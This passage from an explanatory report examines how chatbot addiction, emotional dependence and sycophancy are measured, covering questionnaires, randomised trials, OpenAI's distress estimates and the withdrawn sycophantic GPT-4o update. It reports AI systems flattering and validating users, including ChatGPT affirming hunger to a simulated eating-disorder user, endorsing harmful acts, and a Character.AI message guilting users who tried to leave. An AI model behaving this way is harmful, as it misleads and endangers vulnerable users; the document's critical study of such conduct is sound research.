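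A person who writes that they deleted an app repeatedly and kept going back is describing impaired control, even if "addiction" is the wrong name for it. If even a few of these accounts are accurate, some chatbot users have lost control and suffered for it. That would refute the claim that no such users exist, but it falls short of the convincing evidence that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues asked for, because the accounts cannot show how common the problem is, how long it lasts, or whether the chatbot caused it. Many of the writers mentioned loneliness or excessive daydreaming, and one said that the daydreaming had been a problem long before the chatbot made it more intense.

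The accounts also cannot show that most self-described addicts are unharmed, even though only about one entry in five mentioned conflict. People on Reddit choose what to mention, and may leave out problems with school or sleep that a clinician would have asked about.

Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. They noticed that people used chatbots for a growing range of purposes, and suggested that this might be a form of tolerance. This makes the symptom too easy to find, since anyone who discovers new uses for a good tool would have it. The Generative AI Dependency Scale reflects nearly the opposite decision.

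The University of British Columbia, where Shen is a doctoral student, publicised the study in *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which says that chatbot design could be partly to blame for addiction. The paper's best evidence for this is a message from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, which warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". A regulator could object to that message as manipulative without deciding whether anyone is addicted, but only an experiment could show whether the message keeps people using the service against their will.

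### What the studies say they measure and what they ask

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use published by July 2025. Seventeen came from China, and more than half surveyed college or university students. The reviewers sorted the studies into three strands. The first treats the problem as a behavioural addiction or compulsion. The second concerns cognitive reliance, in which people hand over tasks they should be able to do themselves, and the third concerns emotional dependence on a chatbot. Eight studies did not define the problem.

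A person can have any one of these problems without the others. A student who has ChatGPT write every essay may feel no attachment to it and have no trouble stopping for the day. For her, the important outcome is whether she can still write. Depression scores matter more for a lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot all night. Dagnino and colleagues found that studies of reliance fairly consistently linked it to weaker skills and to worse performance when AI was unavailable. Studies with addiction-type items more often examined depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

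The reviewers then compared the questionnaire items they could obtain with each study's description of what it measured. The items clearly matched in seven of 15 studies of addiction, two of seven studies of cognitive reliance and one of six studies of emotional dependence. Some of the other studies mixed several things together. One study of "AI dependence" in learning asked students whether they found it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, whether it was like an intimate friend, and whether they always preferred it for finding information. A student could agree with the last item because ChatGPT is quick.

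Much of the mismatch arises because researchers adapted scales for social media, smartphones and computers. One study of a companion chatbot took seven items from a scale of fast-food addiction. Another questionnaire, Dependence on AI, which five other studies in the review used, covers feelings of vulnerability, the need to maintain an up-to-date image and the fear of becoming obsolete. An office worker who is afraid of losing her job to AI could score high on several parts of it while hardly using a chatbot.

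Dagnino and colleagues object that most of these scales assume the structure of an addiction instead of testing for it. Of the six studies meant to examine emotional dependence, four used items about addictive behaviour. A lawyer or regulator who cited one of those four as evidence that companion chatbots foster unhealthy attachment would be relying on questions about addictive behaviour.

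## Emotional dependence on ChatGPT in a randomised trial and in OpenAI's counts

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs to a degree that harms the user. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether a chatbot causes it. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies that went beyond such surveys, a randomised trial of ChatGPT with nearly 1,000 people and an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both studies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers only the trial. OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers.

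### The 28-day trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 adults and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished, and they received $100 each. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT (text only, a voice with a professional and emotionally distant manner, or a more engaging voice) and one of three tasks. Some participants had a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, some had an impersonal one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

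Two of the four outcome questionnaires covered loneliness and contact with other people. The third was the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, and the fourth was a nine-item scale of emotional dependence that psychologists had written for human relationships. The trial measured problematic use and emotional dependence separately, which was an improvement on most of the studies of emotional dependence that Dagnino and colleagues had reviewed.

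In the revised abstract of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect on the four outcomes.

Early accounts of the trial reported more effects. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with the MIT team, linked voice to better well-being when people used it briefly, and personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence. Those comparisons adjusted for how long each person had used ChatGPT, which is risky because the version of the chatbot may itself affect how long people talk. If the engaging voice kept people talking for an hour a day instead of ten minutes, and the extra time made them dependent, a comparison between people who had talked for equally long would miss the effect.

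The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because everyone in the trial used it. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. Phang and colleagues say that next time they would add a group with no chatbot. Without one, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so they would have missed any dependence that formed in the first few days and then levelled off. About three in five recruits did not complete the study. If people who grew uneasy about their use were more likely to leave, the finishers would look healthier than the group that started.

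### Heavy use and dependence

Time spent with the chatbot predicted the outcomes better than the assigned version or task did. The heaviest users socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. The correlation between total time and the change in socialising was −.22, so the two share about 5 per cent of their variation.

Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so random assignment doesn't rule out other causes of this result. For example, someone whose closest friend moved away during the trial might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more because of the move. Phang and colleagues found slight evidence of this kind of selection, as people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT a little more (a correlation of −.09).

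The link is also weak evidence that the questionnaire detects dependence, since people who simply like ChatGPT use it more too. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's expert could truthfully say that heavy users did worse, and OpenAI's expert that the randomised comparison found nothing. Neither statement would settle general causation, because the trial did not compare using ChatGPT with not using it.

### A scale written for human partners

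The emotional dependence scale comes from research on people who cannot let go of a partner. *I Can't Do without You*, a 2023 review of treatments for emotional dependence, traces the condition to early experiences with parents or guardians. A child who comes to feel unworthy of love may grow up afraid of abandonment, and as an adult may pursue partners who are self-absorbed, rejecting or unattainable. These expected links form the scale's nomological network, Cronbach and Meehl's term for the theoretical relationships used to test whether a scale measures what it is meant to measure.

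Much of that network has no counterpart in a chatbot. ChatGPT answers at any hour and will not leave the user for someone else, although OpenAI can change or retire a model. A woman who lies awake because her boyfriend has not called and a man who opens ChatGPT whenever he feels low might give similar answers to questions about how much they need the boyfriend or the chatbot. Her answers fit a theory about fear of abandonment, but he may just have found a reliable source of comfort. To show that the scale works for chatbots, researchers would have to find that high scorers dread losing the chatbot, neglect people for it and suffer as a result.

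More careful wording helps only a little. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, an October 2026 study of adolescents, adapts questions about craving from a similar scale, replacing references to partners with references to AI and revising the items that still sounded romantic. Five experts gave the result an average rating of 0.96 out of 1, which is good evidence of content validity. But experts can approve every question and still not know whether an adolescent with a high score is in trouble. Satchell and colleagues made their offline-friend questionnaire by the same kind of substitution, and it was reliable too.

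Researchers also disagree about which behaviour counts as dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship transcripts, counts seeking comfort or emotional support from the AI as dependence. It has separate categories for trusting the AI's personal advice and letting the AI decide emotional questions, such as whether the user is "overthinking" a relationship. By this definition, a person who talks to a chatbot for comfort after a bad day shows dependence even if the conversation helps them. Claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs, a much stricter sign of dependence, appeared in five transcripts, about 7 per cent of those flagged.

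### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

A larger trial found that a chatbot's manner can increase people's attachment to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or the University of Oxford.

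The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, to make its answers more or less relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking included joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user. They multiplied the vector by numbers from −1 to 1 to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, so that they could compare the effects of different levels of this trait. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on earlier chats.

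The trial uses a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two normally rise and fall together, but in addiction they can separate, as when a gambler keeps playing machines he no longer enjoys.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by separation distress, which is how sad people felt when conversations ended. By contrast, this distress rose over the month, most of all in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Users of these versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points, although they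 found the AI no more helpful.

Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the model's manner caused these differences. The differences were largest at a moderate dose of 0.5, and very warm models put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of 0.28.

In the trial, wanting rose while liking fell in 23 per cent of participants, a combination the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". This figure does not estimate how many people were becoming dependent. A person could fit the description with small changes in both ratings, and some people will fit it by chance. Wanting rose in 68 per cent of participants and liking fell in 41 per cent, so if the two had been unrelated, 28 per cent would have shown the combination.

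The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. That number fell to 11 when the relationship-seeking group also discussed personal matters and the cold group discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues call this figure the "number needed to harm", a standard term in epidemiology, but the harm here is a pattern in people's ratings.

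The trial found no average damage to mental health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large average effect is very unlikely. The trial found no lasting benefit either, although people felt slightly better straight after talking to the warmer versions. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). The politics group had improved, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations took up time that could have been better spent.

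These results show little of the functional impairment a psychiatrist would look for, and conversations of fixed length cannot show whether anyone would lose control of their use. The trial might be more useful to a court hearing a claim about design, because it changed one feature of the product and measured what happened to users. The plaintiffs' expert Kara Bagot could not name such an experiment for social media. However, the trial used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, rather than a commercial chatbot as customers use it.

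### Sorting millions of conversations

OpenAI can analyse what people tell ChatGPT as well as what they are willing to report in questionnaires. For the March 2025 study, Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers, each a set of instructions for a language model to judge whether a conversation shows some feature. No person read the conversations. Five classifiers cover the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and potential dependence. The other twenty detect particular signs, such as the user expressing affection or ChatGPT calling the user "honey".

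The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, producing about 36 million labels. OpenAI's summary describes an analysis of nearly 40 million "interactions". If that figure refers to the labels, it makes the sample seem about twelve times as large as it was.

The conversations came from two groups of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Those in the first group had each ranked among the top 1,000 users for voice messages on at least one day, and the second group was a random sample. Even among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Users in the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Harm to a group that small would hardly change an average over all users. Population studies of social media have the same weakness.

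A survey of about 400 people gives some evidence that the labels measure what they are meant to. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. But this agreement between the survey and the classifiers mainly supports the labels for affection, since a contented user may also call ChatGPT a friend. The researchers had also checked each classifier against only a small set of examples.

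### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimates how many ChatGPT users were in trouble in three areas: psychosis, mania and similar emergencies; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for emotional dependence. For each area, the company wrote a "taxonomy", a detailed guide to the relevant signs and how ChatGPT should answer. The table separates figures about users from figures about ChatGPT's answers.

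| Figure | What it describes | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | Users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | Users | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real use | Answers | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with the older GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Answers | 39% | 52% | 42% |
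| Compliant answers in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 | Answers | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

Phang and colleagues cited 400 million weekly users in early 2025. Of that number, 0.07 per cent would be 280,000 people and 0.15 per cent would be 600,000. Some users show signs in more than one area, so adding the three groups together would count them more than once.

The estimates count users whose messages during one week showed "possible signs" of psychosis or mania, which is not a diagnosis. They might include a novelist drafting a scene about a manic character, and they would miss someone in a manic episode who asks only for recipes. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms, since a person can become psychotic for unrelated reasons and then talk to it. A weekly figure may also understate how many people are affected over a year, because different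 people may show signs in different weeks.

It is also unclear which definition of emotional reliance OpenAI's estimate uses. OpenAI's taxonomy covers signs of exclusive attachment "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations". This comes close to requiring functional impairment, and would exclude most of the comfort-seeking that *From Reliance to Overreliance* counts as dependence. But the published figure of 0.15 per cent is for "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which need not harm anyone. A detector applying the stricter definition would have had to infer from chats alone that a person was neglecting friends or work, while under the looser one the figure would include people who are fond of ChatGPT and otherwise fine.

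### Why a rare condition is hard to count

The psychosis estimate is so small that a detector's false positives could outnumber the true cases it finds. Suppose that 0.07 per cent of users are in a psychotic or manic state, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). In a million users there are 700 true cases, and the detector flags 630 of them. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,300 people, or about 999. That makes 1,629 flagged users, or 0.16 per cent of the total, and only about 39 per cent of them are true cases.

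This is a better detector than most medical tests, yet it more than doubles the apparent number of cases. If no users were psychotic, it would still flag 0.1 per cent of them, more than OpenAI's published figure. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a detector that catches a useful share of rare conversations will also produce some false positives. The company does not give its detectors' error rates in the announcement or explain whether it corrected the estimates for those errors.

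If OpenAI knew the error rates, it could correct its count as a regulator could with the invented dependence questionnaire, but a much smaller mistake in those rates would make the result badly wrong. If the real specificity were 99.8 per cent and OpenAI assumed 99.9, the corrected figure would be 0.18 per cent, more than two and a half times the true figure. To tell those two specificities apart, someone would have to check thousands of ordinary users and know for certain that they were well.

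Heavy use adds to the difficulty because each conversation is another chance for a false flag. If a detector wrongly flags one healthy conversation in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, a healthy person who has one conversation a week has a 0.01 per cent chance of a false flag that week, while one who has 20 has a 0.2 per cent chance. Anyone who used these flags to test whether heavy users are more often psychotic would find a link even if none existed.

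OpenAI's figure could be too high or too low. A detector that misses half of the true cases and raises few false alarms would give a figure that is too low, and the announcement doesn't include enough information to tell whether missed cases outnumber false alarms.

### How the definition changes the count

Even a perfect detector would give different estimates of how common mental health conversations are, depending on how they are defined. For *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (*JAMA Network Open*, August 2026), McBain, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Only 0.21 per cent met a narrow definition, which required a real, identifiable person to ask explicitly for help with a psychological problem. About 23 times as many, 4.90 per cent, met a broad definition that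 included any mention of mental health, even in passing.

This helps explain why sources differ on whether mental health use of chatbots is rare or common. McBain and colleagues contrast OpenAI's figure of 0.01 per cent of messages with a report by the advocacy group Common Sense Media that 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions. Survey results also vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who use it for mental health ranged from 3 to 70 per cent.

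The classifier behind the *JAMA Network Open* figures has the same weakness as the detector in the worked example. McBain and colleagues checked it against human reviewers on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. Taken literally, that specificity means the classifier would wrongly flag 5 per cent of unrelated conversations, which could account for the entire broad estimate. The check is even less informative about the narrow estimate, because a random sample of 370 would contain, on average, fewer than one conversation that met the narrow definition. The published margin of error for the narrow figure, 0.20 to 0.22 per cent, includes only sampling error, not the classifier's mistakes.

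The main finding probably holds. About a third of the conversations the classifier flagged in the check were false alarms. Even if the broad estimate had the same share of false alarms and the narrow one were exactly right, the two would differ 15-fold.

McBain and colleagues point out that a company's duty of care may depend on whether an exchange counts as being about mental health. They propose reporting three tiers separately: crises, which a company would need to detect and escalate reliably; requests for help with a clinical problem, which it would need to answer accurately and appropriately; and broader emotional conversations, which it would need to monitor for emotional dependence. Separate reporting would make it harder for a company to respond to a question about lonely teenagers by citing a reassuring figure about psychosis.

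### Measuring the answers instead of the users

Most of the improvements that OpenAI announced in October concern what ChatGPT says, and these could be real even if no user got better. A perfect answer to a man in a manic episode raises the score for compliant answers even if he remains manic. Researchers would have to follow the people who receive better answers to learn whether the answers help.

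Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers for OpenAI and agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. This agreement does not show how well anyone can identify a psychotic or dependent user from a chat.

The clinicians' agreement of 71 to 77 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because two people will often agree by chance. If each of two clinicians approved 70 per cent of answers at random, they would agree 58 per cent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If the clinicians did approve 70 per cent of answers, their kappa would be about 0.31 to 0.45. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair". In the *JAMA Network Open* study, two reviewers agreed on 94 per cent of conversations but had a kappa of only 0.65, because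 most of the conversations obviously had nothing to do with mental health, which made chance agreement likely.

Some disagreement among experts is reasonable. One psychiatrist may want ChatGPT to contradict a delusion gently, and another may prefer it to ask about sleep and suggest a doctor. But when experts differ this often, a 97 per cent compliance score mainly shows that ChatGPT follows OpenAI's own guide.

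The automated scores come from tests graded by language models and described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its report on GPT-5's safety tests. On the emotional reliance test, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7 per cent for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6 per cent for the October version. On the test for delusions, psychosis and mania, it rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent.

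The choice of test cases probably inflates these gains. OpenAI built the tests around situations that its existing models handled badly, to make them difficult. A new model would likely beat the old models' scores on those cases even if it were no better overall. OpenAI does warn that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use.

In the automated tests, unacceptable answers fell by about 95 per cent for emotional reliance and 90 per cent for mental health, but the clinicians found falls of only 42 and 39 per cent. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5, so the gap does not prove that the automated graders are lenient. The clinicians' figures are still safer to quote, because human experts judged the answers.

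OpenAI reported that bad answers fell by 65 to 80 per cent in real use, but these figures are even harder to interpret because it did not publish the rates before and after the fall. A fall of 65 per cent could mean that bad answers went from 20 per cent of difficult conversations to 7 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent.

### A company that defines its own harm

OpenAI chose the three areas, wrote the definitions, built the detectors and set the standard for a good answer. It also holds the conversations and sells the product. A narrower definition of emotional reliance would lower the count of affected users, and a more lenient standard for answers would raise the compliance score. OpenAI reports that outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. Their review gives some protection against careless definitions, but less against ones that suit the company, because OpenAI decides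 which advice to take. OpenAI also cautions that its tools will change, so future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. If it reports a lower figure next year, outsiders may be unable to tell whether fewer people are in trouble or the definition has changed.

There is still a good case for publishing OpenAI's estimates. Nobody outside OpenAI can count ChatGPT's users in distress, and before October 2025 the public debate relied largely on anecdotes and surveys. Even an imperfect figure gives other researchers something to test, as McBain and colleagues did when they took OpenAI's estimate as a starting point. A published figure can also create obligations, because a jury may have to decide what a company knew, as in the K.G.M. case. A company that has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week will find it hard to argue later that it was unaware of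 them.

If lawyers can use every published estimate against the company that made it, other companies may decide not to measure emotional dependence among their users. A legal duty to report would take away that choice, but regulators would then have to define emotional dependence or at least require companies to keep their definitions stable.

OpenAI has already shown it can be more open than it was in October. Phang and colleagues released the instructions for their classifiers, so anyone can read what counts as "potentially dependent" and run the same test on other conversations. The company could do the same for its newer detectors and publish their error rates. Whenever it changes a definition, it could also report one more set of figures under the old definition. Those figures would show whether the number of people who meet a fixed description is going up or down, though they would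 not settle whether emotional reliance is a disorder.

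## Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, six months before OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an item in an AI newsletter.

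### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and explained the training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to write more of the answers that score well. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

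That explanation is plausible, but neither account describes a test in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal. Any estimate of how much the signal contributed is therefore an informed guess.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as maths, coding and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. That research was not yet part of the launch process, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers'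 unease against the good results and released the update.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because people tend to like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. A test of what users like can therefore favour a model because it is sycophantic. The expert testers' impression, though vague, was a more valid sign of this problem than the A/B test results.

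OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions in response to early usage and user feedback, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns. OpenAI's two accounts of the update describe ChatGPT's answers but do not estimate how many of its 500 million weekly users were harmed.

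OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. It also committed to blocking a launch if rough measures or testers' impressions point to problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. This last promise matters most, because it lets staff stop a release before anyone has a validated measure of the harm. But it is voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI is keeping it.

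### Three kinds of test

Researchers most often study sycophancy as open agreement with a user's factual mistakes. Of the 70 papers reviewed in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 44 covered this behaviour. One way to test for it is to object to a model's answer and see whether the model changes it. *SycEval* (2025) did this with maths and medical questions, using objections that ranged from simple doubt to a fake citation. It counted sycophancy in 58 per cent of cases across three models, including GPT-4o, but in about three-quarters of those cases the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one. The more worrying change, from right to wrong, occurred in only 15 per cent of all cases.

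A second approach tests whether a model endorses a claim because the user stated it. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) added a sentence saying which answer the user believed to an objection that had named no answer. In three small open models, this raised the share of multiple-choice replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points. Some of that rise was useful, because the user suggested the right answer whenever the model had started with a wrong one. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* accounts for this by also measuring whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

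The same experiment casts doubt on *SycEval*'s finding that models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer than after it. The milder objections in *SycEval* named an answer only when they came first. When Gupta and colleagues named an answer in both versions, the result reversed in three of five comparisons. Anyone who cites a sycophancy score as evidence about a product should therefore be ready to show the exact wording of the test.

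Tests of excessive validation examine how a model responds to the user's conduct. *ELEPHANT* (2025) calls such validation "social sycophancy" and defines it as excessive preservation of a person's desired self-image. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 per cent of cases on average.

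The models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent, excluding replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the act. A typical model gave a clear verdict on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say their results hold when they also count implicit endorsement.

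The comparison with humans in the Reddit test is partly circular. Cheng and colleagues chose posts that the forum had condemned, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design, and any model that disagreed with the forum looked sycophantic. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who objected that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social life, where people flatter one another too. A friend who heard the same story might well take the poster's side. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and much else. They also said their findings held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead.

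### Separating sycophancy from error

A model can endorse a false claim because the user believes it or because the model is wrong. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 false claims. It endorses 60 per cent of them when the user asserts them and 45 per cent when no one does. Only the 15-point difference is evidence of sycophancy, and the rest is error. Reporting that the model was sycophantic 60 per cent of the time would overstate the problem fourfold.

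Discriminant validity requires a measure to distinguish the two. Without the neutral question, a test can even rank models in the wrong order, as adding a second invented model shows.

| Model | False claims endorsed when the user asserts them | False claims endorsed when nobody does | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| B | 35% | 5% | 30 points |

Model B endorses fewer falsehoods than Model A but is twice as sycophantic, so its developer needs to make it less deferential. Model A's developer mainly needs to make it better informed.

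Even the 15 points may not all be sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's statement can be valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. A third version of the question, which attributes the claim to a stranger, would help show how much of the shift depends on the user. If Model A endorsed 55 per cent of the claims in that version, most of its shift would occur whoever made the claim, and only 5 points would come from the fact that the user did. Pushback tests also need a control, since a model may change some of its answers when a user just repeats the question.

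### Whether the measures agree

Tests of sycophancy often disagree about which models are worst. Ye and colleagues note that *SycEval* ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranked it as the least. This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because *SycEval* compared only three models and their scores were within six points of one another. *Syco-bench* offers better evidence because it gives the same models four tests, including one for siding with the user in an argument and one for playing along with delusional statements. *PARROT* (2025) puts the correlations between these tests below 0.3, which is poor convergent validity for a single trait by Campbell and Fiske's standards.

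Either some of the tests are bad or sycophancy is several different things. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) supports the second explanation. It reports that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise corresponded to different patterns of activity inside the models, and that researchers could strengthen or weaken one without affecting the other. A company could therefore train a model to stop agreeing with users' factual errors, truthfully report less sycophancy, and still sell a model that flatters users.

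Experts also disagree about how sycophantic particular behaviours are. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, 94 per cent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI. But when the respondents rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only .18, where 1 would be perfect. The group's average had a reliability of .96, but averaging 106 people's ratings gives a figure that high even when individuals agree this weakly. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while deference shown through tone or a reluctance to criticise scored close to zero.

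Empathy is especially hard to separate from sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-item questionnaire with 877 people who read and rated chatbot conversations. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. Two of the eight items are about whether the chatbot was enthusiastic or excited, so a cheerful chatbot tutor that corrected every mistake would still score points for sycophancy.

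*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests sycophancy and emotional support in separate scenarios. In the sycophancy scenarios, one AI plays a user who keeps pressing for agreement, and another judges the replies of the model being tested. Eight recent models each failed between 26 and 64 per cent of these scenarios. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its failure rate fell from 27 to 3 per cent. However, in the emotional support scenarios, its rate of ignoring, distorting or overriding what the user had shared rose from 1 to 15 per cent. A company that tested only for sycophancy would have recorded an improvement and missed this increase.

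These failure rates do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues made two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that an AI model had failed. By contrast, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, according to Ye and colleagues. The two studies define and sample sycophancy differently, so the gap between their rates is weak evidence of whose models are better.

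### What sycophantic answers do to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI for eight rounds. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the others.

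| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the content of the replies changed people's judgments. Neither a warm style nor the label made a significant difference to either rating. The live chat, which is the best guide to ordinary use, had the smallest effects, with willingness to repair falling by about half a point.

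Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. The paper's title calls this "dependence", but intending to use an AI again is much weaker than emotional dependence.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they cannot show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after reading or chatting, not what they later did.

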